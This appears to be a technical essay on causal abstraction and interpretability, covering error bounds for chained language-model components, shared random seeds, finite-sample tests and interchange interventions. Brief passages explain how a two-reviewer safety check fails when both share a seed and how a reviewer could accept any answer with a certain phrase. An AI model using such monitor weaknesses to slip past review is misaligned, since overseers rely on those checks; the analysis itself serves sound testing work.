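| Easy | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 0.06 |

The prediction fails because the writer never sends the mix of texts that the team used to test the reviewer. The writer's correct answers are always w1 for easy questions and w2 for hard ones. The summary would need two acceptance probabilities for correct answers, 0.9 for easy questions and 0.7 for hard ones, but it has only one.

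Testing the reviewer on the writer's own output helps only a little. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the team would measure 0.82, the average over the writer's own correct answers. The joined summary would then predict the overall acceptance rate correctly, at 0.665, but its predictions of 0.76 for easy questions and 0.57 for hard ones would be wrong. The summary would also become inaccurate if somebody changed the writer's habits or the mix of questions.

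### Two tests that combine, but not with each other

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, analyse this situation for any chain A → B → C in which the modeller merges values. Unless the two rules happen to be tuned to each other, the coarse model works in only two cases:

- C responds in the same way to all the values of B that the modeller has merged.
- The mix of merged values within B does not depend on A.

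The reviewer responds differently to w1 and w2, and the writer's mix of them depends on the question, so neither case applies here.

Each case has its own test for a single component. Write f₁ and f₂ for the low-level rules of the writer and the reviewer, as kernels, and g₁ and g₂ for their high-level rules. To test a component by mapping up, we give it a low-level input, map the output to the high level, and compare the result with the high-level rule's output. The two must agree for every low-level input. If both components pass, so does the whole:

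$$\tau_V \circ f_2 \circ f_1 \;=\; g_2 \circ \tau_W \circ f_1 \;=\; g_2 \circ g_1 \circ \tau_X.$$

The first equality holds because the reviewer matches its summary on every text, and therefore on any mix of texts. The second holds because the writer matches its summary on every question.

To test by filling in, we choose a fixed rule ε that turns each high-level value back into low-level ones, such as "replace 'correct' with w1 or w2, each with probability one half". Filling in the input and running the low-level rule must then give the same result as running the high-level rule and filling in its output. This test also carries over to the whole, since

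$$f_2 \circ f_1 \circ \varepsilon_X \;=\; f_2 \circ \varepsilon_W \circ g_1 \;=\; \varepsilon_V \circ g_2 \circ g_1.$$

Englberger and Dhami define causal abstraction separately for each kind of test. With an even mix of w1 and w2, the errors are the interventional consistency and interventional superresolution consistency of Zennaro and colleagues. The writer's error is 0 for mapping up and 0.45 for filling in, and the reviewer's is 0.1 for mapping up and 0 for filling in.

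The writer's team tested its component by mapping low-level states up to high-level ones, while the reviewer's team tested its component by filling in low-level details from high-level states. Each proof requires both components to pass the same test, so zero error on two different tests guarantees nothing about the combination. The writer fails the filling-in test because its correct answers to easy questions are all w1, whereas ε would fill in w2 for half of them.

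Filling in can be the right choice when details vary for reasons unrelated to the causes in the model. If the writer tossed a coin to decide whether to show its working, the acceptance probability of 0.8 would be right for both easy and hard questions. Englberger and Dhami suggest using this idea to group voters who initially have different opinions. Suppose Ann votes "yes" with odds of 1 to 1 and Bob with odds of 3 to 1, and an advertisement doubles both odds. If exactly one of them votes "yes", it is Bob with probability 3/4, whether or not the advertisement has aired. A model that keeps only the number of "yes" votes can therefore fill in the individual votes without information about the advertisement.

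The result of the filling-in test depends on what the neighbouring components do. A reviewer that passes it with one writer can fail it with another, and passing it guarantees nothing about an operator who always supplies w1. A component that people will connect to different neighbours should pass the mapping-up test.

### Mechanism-level abstraction

Lorenz and Tull build the mapping-up test into a definition. A constructive abstraction is mechanism-level if every high-level rule has its own counterpart, assembled from low-level rules, with these properties:

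- The counterpart's inputs are the low-level groups of the variable's direct causes, and nothing else.
- For every low-level input, running the counterpart and mapping up gives the same result as mapping up and running the high-level rule.
- Connecting the counterparts as the high-level graph prescribes reproduces the wiring of the low-level model, including when somebody sets whole groups.

The original writer and reviewer fail because the reviewer responds differently to w1 and w2. Giving C three values (correct with working, correct without working, and wrong) makes them pass, and the joined summary then correctly predicts 0.83 and 0.50. Adding an arrow from the question to the verdict, the other repair described earlier, also gives the correct predictions, but the abstraction is still not mechanism-level because the new rule for V is wrong when somebody supplies w1 in answer to a hard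 question.

A theorem in the same paper uses only the low-level graph and the grouping to determine which constructive abstractions are mechanism-level. For a high-level variable X, let α(X) be the set of low-level variables in X's group, plus all those with a path into that group that avoids the groups of X's direct causes. These are the variables that can affect X without the high-level graph showing how.

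| Low-level rules | Condition on the grouping | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No set α(X) contains a member of another variable's group. | simple |
| Random | No two of the sets α(X) overlap. | extra-simple |

(A third version of the theorem, for a notation that can't simplify away unused outputs, also requires each low-level variable in a direct cause's group to have a path to the effect's group, unless that cause is an input to the whole model.)

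The theorem also holds in the other direction. If the counterparts match their high-level rules and the wiring meets the condition, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. It then correctly predicts the effect of every intervention that sets whole groups, even if nobody has intervened on the assembled system. Lorenz and Tull find it perhaps surprising that rules and input–output behaviour are enough to define this class, with no mention of interventions. They are enough because an intervention on a whole group only replaces a component with a constant, and the other components already match for every input, including that constant.

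Constructive abstraction is less strict than mechanism-level abstraction because it requires only that the high-level model's predictions be correct. Suppose questions come in several languages and the writer answers in the language of the question, which affects neither how often the answer is correct nor what the reviewer does. One group contains the answer's correctness and its language, and tau keeps only the correctness. The high-level model can then leave out any arrow from the question to the answer and still predict the effect of every intervention correctly. But the abstraction isn't mechanism-level, because the writer needs to know the language of the question to produce a text, and the high-level rule for C doesn't have that input. In Lorenz and Tull's example, too, a group depends on a variable that the corresponding high-level variable doesn't depend on.

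This failure doesn't harm predictions, but it matters to anyone who wants to remove the writer and run it separately, because the writer depends on a connection that the high-level diagram doesn't show. The modeller can easily fix this by adding the arrow and letting the high-level rule ignore it, or by dropping the answer's language from the group. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest has a simple grouping.

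Englberger and Dhami had arrived at nearly the same notion a few months earlier. Their main definition requires every high-level rule to be compatible with the rules of the corresponding low-level cluster, and they state as a theorem that this is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions. Lorenz and Tull say that the definition needs a fix, after which it coincides with mechanism-level abstraction. The agreement has to cover interventions on several variables at once. If Z is the exclusive or of two fair coins, setting either coin alone leaves Z equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a high-level model in which Z ignores both coins would pass every test that sets one variable.

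### Adding up the errors

Few components match their summaries exactly. For a component with low-level rule f and high-level rule g, define its error as the worst case over all low-level inputs z:

$$e = \max_z\; d_{TV}\Big(\tau\big(f(\cdot \mid z)\big),\; g\big(\cdot \mid \tau(z)\big)\Big).$$

For two components in sequence, we can compare the real system with the joined summary through a hybrid that consists of the real writer and the high-level reviewer:

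$$d_{TV}\big(\tau_V f_2 f_1,\; g_2 g_1 \tau_X\big) \;\le\; d_{TV}\big(\tau_V f_2 f_1,\; g_2 \tau_W f_1\big) + d_{TV}\big(g_2 \tau_W f_1,\; g_2 g_1 \tau_X\big) \;\le\; e_2 + e_1.$$

The real system and the hybrid differ only in the reviewer. Both reviewers receive the same mix of texts, so the distance between the outcomes is at most the reviewer's worst error. The hybrid and the joined summary differ only in the writer, and passing both writers' outputs through the same high-level reviewer can't increase the distance between them. The error of the whole is therefore at most the sum of the worst errors of its parts. (The bound for successive abstractions has a similar proof, but there the steps simplify the same system repeatedly.)

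In the example, the sum is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which bounds the actual errors of 0.09 and 0.06. Anyone who knows the writer's mix can get a tighter bound by averaging the reviewer's errors over that mix. The averages are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for easy questions and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for hard ones, which here equal the actual errors. However, they must redo the calculation whenever the writer changes.

For a longer chain, we replace one real component at a time with its summary and add up the changes. Ten components with an error of 0.02 each give a bound of 0.2. The actual error can come close to this. If each of ten steps spoils a good document with probability 0.02, and the high-level model assigns this probability 0, the chance that the document ends up spoiled is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The same expression is also a general bound, slightly tighter than the sum.

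The argument still holds when the connections between components branch, as long as they form no loops. An intervention that sets a whole group replaces a component with a constant at both levels, so the sum no longer includes that component's error. Under W ← w1, for example, only the reviewer's error remains.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence for a chain of components is at most the sum of the components' worst divergences, whereas small divergences in successive abstractions could produce an enormous total. The bound holds because the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence for the first variable plus the average divergence for the next variable given the first. For easy questions, the writer contributes 0 bits and the reviewer contributes 0.9 × 0.053 = 0.048 bits.

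When there are many small errors, adding up divergences can give a much tighter bound than adding up total variations. Suppose ten components each have a worst divergence of 0.001 bits. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation in terms of divergence, limits each component's total variation to 0.019, and these limits add up to 0.19. Adding the divergences first gives 0.01 bits, and the inequality then limits the total variation of the whole chain to 0.059.

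### Shared seeds

The sum bound assumes that every component draws its own random numbers. Suppose two components each toss a fair coin, and the high-level model describes each one exactly, as a fair coin. If the components use the same seed, their coins always agree, while two independent coins agree only half the time. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is then 0.5, although the component errors sum to 0.

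Suppose a system uses two reviewers as a safety check. It releases an answer only if both accept it, and each accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.2.

| Verdicts on a wrong answer | Separate seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| One accepts | 0.32 | 0 |
| Both reject | 0.64 | 0.80 |

With the same seed, the second reviewer catches no wrong answers that the first one missed, so five times as many get through as the high-level model predicts. Testing each reviewer alone cannot reveal this, because each one still accepts 20% of wrong answers. A test has to run both on the same texts and compare their verdicts on each one.

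Components in sequence can have the same problem. Suppose the writer and the reviewer use the same seed, with the thresholds described at the start. On an easy question, a seed below 0.9 makes the writer produce w1 and the reviewer accept it. A higher seed makes the writer produce w3, which the reviewer always rejects because it accepts w3 only when the seed is below 0.2. The system accepts 90% of answers to easy questions, while the joined summary predicts 74%. The error of 0.16 exceeds the bound of 0.1. An engineer who fixes one seed for every call, to make runs reproducible, could cause this error without changing the measured behaviour of any component.

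An example from Lorenz and Tull shows why the theorem's condition is stricter for random rules. A variable W influences Z, which influences both X and Y. The high-level model drops Z and draws arrows from W to X and from W to Y, so the rules for X and Y each compute Z separately. This grouping is acceptable if Z is a deterministic function of W, because both computations give the same value. If Z is random, the two values can differ, and the high-level model loses the dependence between X and Y that comes from sharing Z. In the theorem's terms, Z belongs to both α(X) and α(Y). Englberger and Dhami exclude the same case with a graph rule that forbids deleting a variable with arrows to two others.

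The straightforward fix is to keep the shared source as a high-level variable. If the source is a seed, both components become deterministic functions of it, and each summary must match its component for every seed. If the modeller also controls the system, they can remove the problem by giving each component its own seed.

### Numerical errors and how far they stretch

Total variation distance never grows when probabilities pass through another component, but a numerical error can. For example, a component that doubles its input also doubles any error in it.

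Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study this for agents that coordinate several modules, such as payment and shipping services. Their subject is the world model, which an agent uses to predict what its actions will do, and they build it by joining separate models of the modules. In a linear system, let T_v be the total effect that a unit of change in module v has on the module of interest, added up over all paths. If each module's own predictions have a mean squared error of at most ε, and the world model includes all the real connections, then the joined prediction has a root-mean-square error of at most

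$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\; \sum_v \|T_v\|.$$

This is again a sum of component errors, now weighted. If three modules run in sequence and each doubles any change in its input, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the final error can be seven times the error of a single module.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves an error bound for nonlinear rules. Its method learns high-level "factors" from low-level measurements. Each factor summarizes some low-level variables and influences others, so factors and low-level variables alternate along every causal path. The theorem assumes that the learned rules are Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit to how much each can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The average squared error of the factors is then at most a constant times the total squared error of the one-step predictions. The constant depends on these limits and on the shape of the graph,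 which must have no cycles.

The one-step errors in this theorem are averages over data from the whole system. Each rule is therefore tested on the inputs it actually gets from its neighbours, unlike the reviewer, which was tested on equal numbers of w1 and w2. In the joined model, a rule also gets slightly wrong inputs from the rules before it, and the Lipschitz limit bounds how much these errors can change its output. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for temperatures or neural activations, but less natural for a reviewer that reads text, since changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

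The constant can be very loose for long chains. Let r be the squared error of each one-step prediction, and suppose that no rule stretches anything. The proof then gives

$$\delta_n \le 2r + 2\,\delta_{n-1}$$

for the squared error δₙ of the nth factor in a chain, so the bound doubles at every step and reaches 2,046r after ten. Adding root-mean-square errors instead gives at most ten times √r, or a squared error of 100r. The theorem is good evidence that accurate one-step predictions lead to an accurate abstraction, but its constant is a poor estimate of the actual error.

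### Feedback loops

In many agent systems, a later component sends output back to an earlier one. For example, a reviewer that rejects an answer may send comments to the writer, who tries again. We can remove the loop by treating each round as a new set of components, but every round then adds its errors to the sum. If the reviewer's error is 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after ten rounds. The bound is useless from then on, because a total variation distance can't exceed 1.

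Numerical errors have no such ceiling. Song and Cai collect the direct effects between modules in a matrix B, whose entries say how much a unit of change in one module shifts another. If ξ is the list of errors that the modules' models make by themselves, the error after L passes is

$$\big(I + B + B^2 + \dots + B^L\big)\,\xi.$$

The sum converges to (I − B)⁻¹ξ if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. If B has an eigenvalue that equals 1 or is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the errors have a component along the corresponding eigenvector, the sum grows without limit. The paper proves this divergence for normal matrices, which have perpendicular eigenvectors.

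Suppose there are two modules, where a unit of error in module 1 causes an error of a in module 2, and a unit of error in module 2 causes an error of b in module 1. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues ±√(ab), so if a and b are positive, errors stay bounded exactly when ab is below 1. With a = 2 and b = 0.4, errors stay bounded even though one connection doubles them, but an error of 1 in module 1 still grows to 5 in that module and 10 in module 2. If b rises to 0.6, the product is 1.2, and any error in module 1 grows without bound.

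The spectral radius of B is informative only if there is a loop. Without one, some power of B is zero, so the spectral radius of B is zero however strongly the modules amplify errors. For example, a chain of three connections that each multiply an error by 10 multiplies it by 1,000 overall.

For normal matrices, Song and Cai also limit the final mean squared error to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_\lambda |1 - \lambda|^2},$$

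where λ runs over the eigenvalues and ε now limits the squared error of all the modules together. This formula can be too optimistic when influence is lopsided. In the stable example above, it would allow the squared error to grow by a factor of 90, but the true worst case is 154. And the only normal matrix without loops is the one in which no module influences any other, so the formula is of no use for a chain. The norm of (I − B)⁻¹ gives a valid limit in all stable cases.

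The paper's experiments instead test whether an agent does better with a world model that includes causal connections than with one that learns only which events tend to follow each other. In a simulated system with a hidden common cause, strengthening that cause raised the mean squared error of the model without causal connections from 0.043 to 16.3, while a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. The gap between the two models also grew from 3.39 to 4.24 as the causal chain lengthened from one step to eight, but it was only 3.31 at six steps.

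No experiment varied the spectral radius, so the stability condition has mathematical support but hasn't been tested directly. The causal model's error was 0.040 at every depth, so these runs didn't show errors building up in a joined causal model.

The method helped agents complete tasks. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, success rose from 37% with the sequence model to 50%. On a benchmark of customer service tasks for shops, it rose from 33% to 55%. However, agents given the true causal structure did worse than agents with the full method, succeeding on 43% and 52% of tasks respectively. In another comparison, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the causal structure. Task success therefore depends heavily on how the agent uses the information, which makes it a weak measure of the joined model's accuracy.

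### Several low-level models of one system

So far, the components have been consecutive parts of one low-level model. Researchers may instead have several models of overlapping parts of the same system, each with its own variables and level of detail. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* gives the example of a forest, where one model covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. The goal is to combine them into one coarser model of humans, predators, deer and squirrels.

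An embedding maps each detailed model into the part of the coarse model that it describes. For example, adding the two deer species gives "deer", and adding wolves and eagles gives "predators". The arrows among the variables in that part must agree with those in the detailed model, including influences that pass through variables outside the part. The error is the largest distance between the two routes over all effects among the variables in that part, so it does not measure the rest of the coarse model.

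Embeddings make it possible to pool data. In a simulation, the paper used 2,000 samples from one forest model and 4,000 from the other to estimate the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the estimate was 0.34 with the smaller dataset alone, 0.77 with the larger one alone and 0.22 with both. Both datasets came from the same simulated forest, so data from real studies of different forests might not combine as well.

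Even if every embedding is exact, the coarse model may not be unique. The paper shows this with one model of X and Y and another of Y and Z, which together don't determine how Z depends on X and Y jointly. It conjectures that the coarse model's distributions would be unique if every causal arrow and every shared outside cause were constrained by at least one embedding.

Taken literally, this isn't enough. Suppose hunters and predators are each present half the time, independently of each other, and both can affect whether the deer population declines. One study covers hunters and deer, and the other covers predators and deer. Both find that the chance of a decline is 0.4 without the hunters or predators in question and 0.6 with them. Each arrow has a study of its own, but very different coarse models fit both:

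| Present in the forest | Chance of decline, model A | Chance of decline, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only hunters, or only predators | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 |

In model A, adding predators to a forest with hunters halves the chance of a decline. In model B, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. The studies can't distinguish these models because neither study observes all the inputs to the rule for deer.

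If no hidden cause influences two of the coarse variables, it is enough for each coarse variable to appear in some detailed model together with all of its direct causes. An exact embedding of that model then determines the variable's rule for every combination of inputs, and the rules together determine the effect of every intervention. For the forest, this means at least one study has to include hunters, predators and deer together.

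## Testing an abstraction claim from finite samples

So far, we have known every probability in the writer and reviewer example exactly. In practice, somebody has to estimate them from a limited number of runs, and the estimates will differ slightly from the high-level model's figures even if the match is perfect. For instance, if the reviewer accepts a text with probability 0.5, the acceptance rate over 100 runs will be off by about 0.04 on average. The following procedure separates chance differences from real errors:

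1. Before testing, fix tau, omega, the list of interventions, the distance and the largest acceptable error.
2. Run the low-level system many times under each intervention, with a fresh seed each time.
3. Use tau to map every output to the high level.
4. Compare the resulting frequencies with the high-level model's probabilities.
5. Report an interval for the error under each intervention, along with the number of runs.

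A search over many maps can find one that scores well by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated maps on 100 test cases, and each map has a 50% chance of being right on each case. The best map will score about 0.59 on average. Anyone who learns a map from data should therefore freeze it and then test it on new inputs. The same applies to a high-level probability estimated from a sample.

For real text, tau also needs a grader, a person or program that decides whether an answer is correct. The grader's mistakes become part of tau, so the claim is about answers this grader marks as correct.

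### How many runs a claim needs

Let p be the true acceptance rate under some intervention and p̂ the rate in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to δ and solving for n gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. The inequality holds for every p, so it is conservative. The usual normal approximation gives 385 runs if p is 0.5 and 139 if it is 0.9, but it is less reliable for rates near 0 or 1.

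With 100 interventions, we can expect up to five of the separate 95% intervals to miss the true value. For all 100 to hold at once with 95% confidence, we allow each a 0.05% chance of missing. This requires ln(4,000)/0.005 = 1,658.8, or 1,659 runs per intervention and 165,900 in total.

For the writer's three texts, the same calculation gives 958 runs each. The results might look like this:

| Intervention | Observed acceptance | Interval | High-level model | Error |
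|---|---|---|---|---|
| W ← w1 | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| W ← w2 | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| W ← w3 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.06 |

These results refute an exact match and support the claim that the error is at most 0.16 for these texts. They don't show whether the error is at most 0.1. No number of runs can confirm an exact match, because the interval always has some width.

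Total variation takes more runs when there are more possible outcomes, because every event's frequency has to be close to its probability. With K outcomes there are 2^K − 2 events to check, leaving out the impossible and the certain one, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big((2^K-2)/\delta\big)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The four combinations of answer and verdict require 1,127 runs, and ten outcomes require 1,986. A thousand different texts would require 139,229, so it helps to map outputs to a few high-level values before comparing them.

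These numbers cover only the interventions that someone has run. The reviewer might accept any answer that contains a certain phrase, and tests on texts without the phrase would never reveal this. A worst-case claim therefore remains unproven until someone has tested every intervention on the list or has a separate argument about the untested ones. Random sampling supports a weaker claim. If a researcher draws 100 interventions at random from a stated distribution and the high-level model is within tolerance for all of them, then with 95% confidence it would fail for less than 3% of that distribution, though its errors there could still be large.

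### Interchange interventions

For a system of language models, the interventions are often obvious, such as giving the reviewer a particular text. Inside a neural network, it is less clear which values to set, because most combinations of activations never occur. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input and replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input.

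*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, and that some location L contains their sum. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the value at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The output has to match the hypothesis for every pair of inputs, and 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs, so researchers with larger networks test a sample.

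Interchange interventions can reveal errors that ordinary runs do not. For instance, the high-level model with an arrow from the question to the verdict gives the right acceptance rate for every question, but inserting w1 from an easy question into a run on a hard one exposes the error.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled pairs for which the two models give the same output. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write it as

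$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(y_k^{H}) = \tau(y_k^{L})\big],$$

where the two y's are the high-level and low-level outputs for the kth pair, and tau turns the network's output into a single token. Researchers normally pick the most likely token, which discards the probabilities.

In both models of the running example, the most likely verdict is "accept" for every correct answer and "reject" for every wrong one. The original high-level model therefore scores 100%, although it is wrong by 0.1 for w1 and w2. It would still score 100% if the reviewer accepted w2 with probability only 0.51. With many possible outputs, a model can score 100% with almost any error. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.02 and 98 others 0.01 each, while the high-level model always produces the first token. They agree on the most likely output, but their total variation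 distance is 0.98. The score can also exaggerate small differences. If one model accepts an answer with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, they count as disagreeing completely on that answer.

If the output is a single token, a researcher can compare the two distributions directly without sampling, because the network calculates the probability of every token. Longer outputs require repeated runs and the procedure above.

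### Certifying an average

Testing a claim about the average over interventions takes far fewer runs than testing one about every intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) gives a method for testing claims about the average. The researcher specifies a distribution over inputs and a distribution over interventions. Each run draws an input and an intervention and produces a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many interventions there are.

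The guarantee covers only this average. If 100 interventions are equally likely and the average error is 0.05, five of them could be wrong every time.

A researcher who checks the results after every run and stops when they look good has many chances to be lucky, so the figure of 738 is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance. Asiaee's intervals hold at every sample size simultaneously, which makes it safe to stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among the sample sizes:

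$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to δ. The price is high, since a margin of 0.05 now takes 4,172 runs.

A second version is based on betting. For each possible average m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. We can therefore rule out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, this method rules out wrong values of m quickly.

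By default, the method draws interventions from the stated distribution. It can also draw some, for example 30%, from a second distribution that favours suspected failures. It then weights each score by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity, and with a 30% share no weight exceeds 1.43.

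In the main experiment, Asiaee reduced one layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256, using four methods. The interventions replaced the values of some remaining units with their values on another image. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the twelve reduced networks could be certified as agreeing with the original at least 90% of the time. The best, which kept the 256 units whose activity varied most, reached 69%. The same network reached 99% when the chance was 10%, so an agreement figure is uninformative without the swap rate. At the 10% rate, the betting method certified at least 90% agreement after 64 runs and at least 95% after 252, while the simpler method needed 1,141 and 6,888.

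The choice of score also affected the measured fidelity. At a swap rate of 50%, one abstraction had a fidelity of 0.674 when the score compared only the most likely outputs and 0.578 when it used a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The confidence intervals didn't overlap, and with a pass mark of 0.62 the abstraction would pass on the first score and fail on the second. At swap rates of 20% or less, the choice of score made no detectable difference.

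Asiaee also tested a related claim, that certain attention heads (components that move information between words) in the language model GPT-2 Small support a behaviour. Restoring the activations of 13 heads recovered about 97% of the behaviour on average. The betting method certified recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs and at least 95% after 357.

A sampler that learned from earlier failures to search for new ones needed more runs than plain random sampling. It took a median of 3,800 runs rather than 1,217 to certify a fairly good abstraction, and 118 rather than 88 to show that a poor one was poor. Each comparison had only five repetitions, but the results give no reason to prefer the more complicated sampler for certification.

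Asiaee's networks are deterministic, so the method needs some care with systems that have random outputs. Suppose a reviewer and its high-level model both accept a text with probability 0.8. Their output distributions are identical, but with separate seeds their verdicts differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of runs. A test that counts disagreements would therefore reject an exact abstraction. For short outputs, the score can be the distance between the two models' output distributions, which requires no sampling of outputs. Longer outputs require repeated runs under each intervention.

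### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A high score is weak evidence for a hypothesis if the researcher could have found an equally good map for almost any other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens when the map is unrestricted. They consider reversible maps that turn a layer's activations into new variables, like the rotation of two neurons described earlier. An interchange intervention replaces some of these variables with their values from another input, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations.

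The theorem says that any algorithm for a task matches any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some activations that make it the network's most likely output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
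- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on mixtures that no ordinary input produces. The map can send each of these to any activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Because there are only countably many mixtures and uncountably many activations lead to each answer, the map can send every mixture to different activations and stay reversible. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. The theorem concerns only the most likely answer. It doesn't cover tests that compare whole distributions, which would require activations that produce each of the algorithm's output distributions.

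The experiments suggest that researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained flexible maps (reversible neural networks) on a million interventions. The maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, even though such models can't do the task.

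One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues give good evidence for this from another experiment, in which they trained small networks to follow one of two algorithms for the same logical task. With linear maps, the algorithm the network had learned scored almost perfectly from the second layer on, and the other scored about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which one the network had learned. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task.

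The other reply is to test on inputs that differ from the training inputs in some important way. The original test of the name task used new sentences, but their names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely new names on the largest model, even the flexible map failed on the random network. On the trained network, it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names therefore showed that the match on the random network was false, but this test involved only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that new inputs can distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network.

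Huang and colleagues used linear maps to predict models' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They located the variables of known algorithms using ordinary inputs, then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter to the task, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. They used the variables to predict whether the model would answer these changed inputs correctly. Their best method improved the average AUC-ROC, the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, by 13.84% over earlier methods. This suggests that the linear maps found something the models also use on new inputs.

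These objections apply mainly to maps that researchers learn from a network's activations. In the writer and reviewer example, tau depends only on whether an answer is correct, and nobody adjusts it to improve the match.

### Several explanations that all pass

Several explanations may still pass after the maps are restricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or of two bits.

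They first looked for groups of neurons that matched the internal variables of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They then worked in the other direction, starting from parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

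Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started with algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started with parts of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

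Some of this variety may be harmless, since a mapping to either of two layers can be right if both contain the same bit. The test for the 45,543 interpretations was also weaker, requiring consistent values but no interventions. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are a more serious problem, because they are conflicting accounts of what the network computes. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the left-out neurons don't matter, as the faithfulness test described earlier does. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

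### From a passed test to a claim about the mechanism

Calling an explanation a "mechanism" often suggests that it is the only one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interventions usually support only a claim about their average effect on the tested prompts. Suppose that changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests. This shows that the change causes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are the only mechanism for refusal or that the change will work on new kinds of attack. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In the exclusive-or network, that set includes both algorithms.

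They add that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt need stronger evidence than claims about average effects. Researchers who control the network can often get this evidence by storing the seed and rerunning the same prompt with the intervention. There is no such evidence for interventions nobody has run.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. Eight relied at least partly on a score instead. A second audit, of 30 papers, had a similar result, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the full papers contain.

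Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. They name two assumptions for causal abstraction: that the match between the network and the algorithm holds under interventions, and that the search found a real match rather than a statistical accident. Applying the same search to a randomly initialised network tests the second assumption directly.

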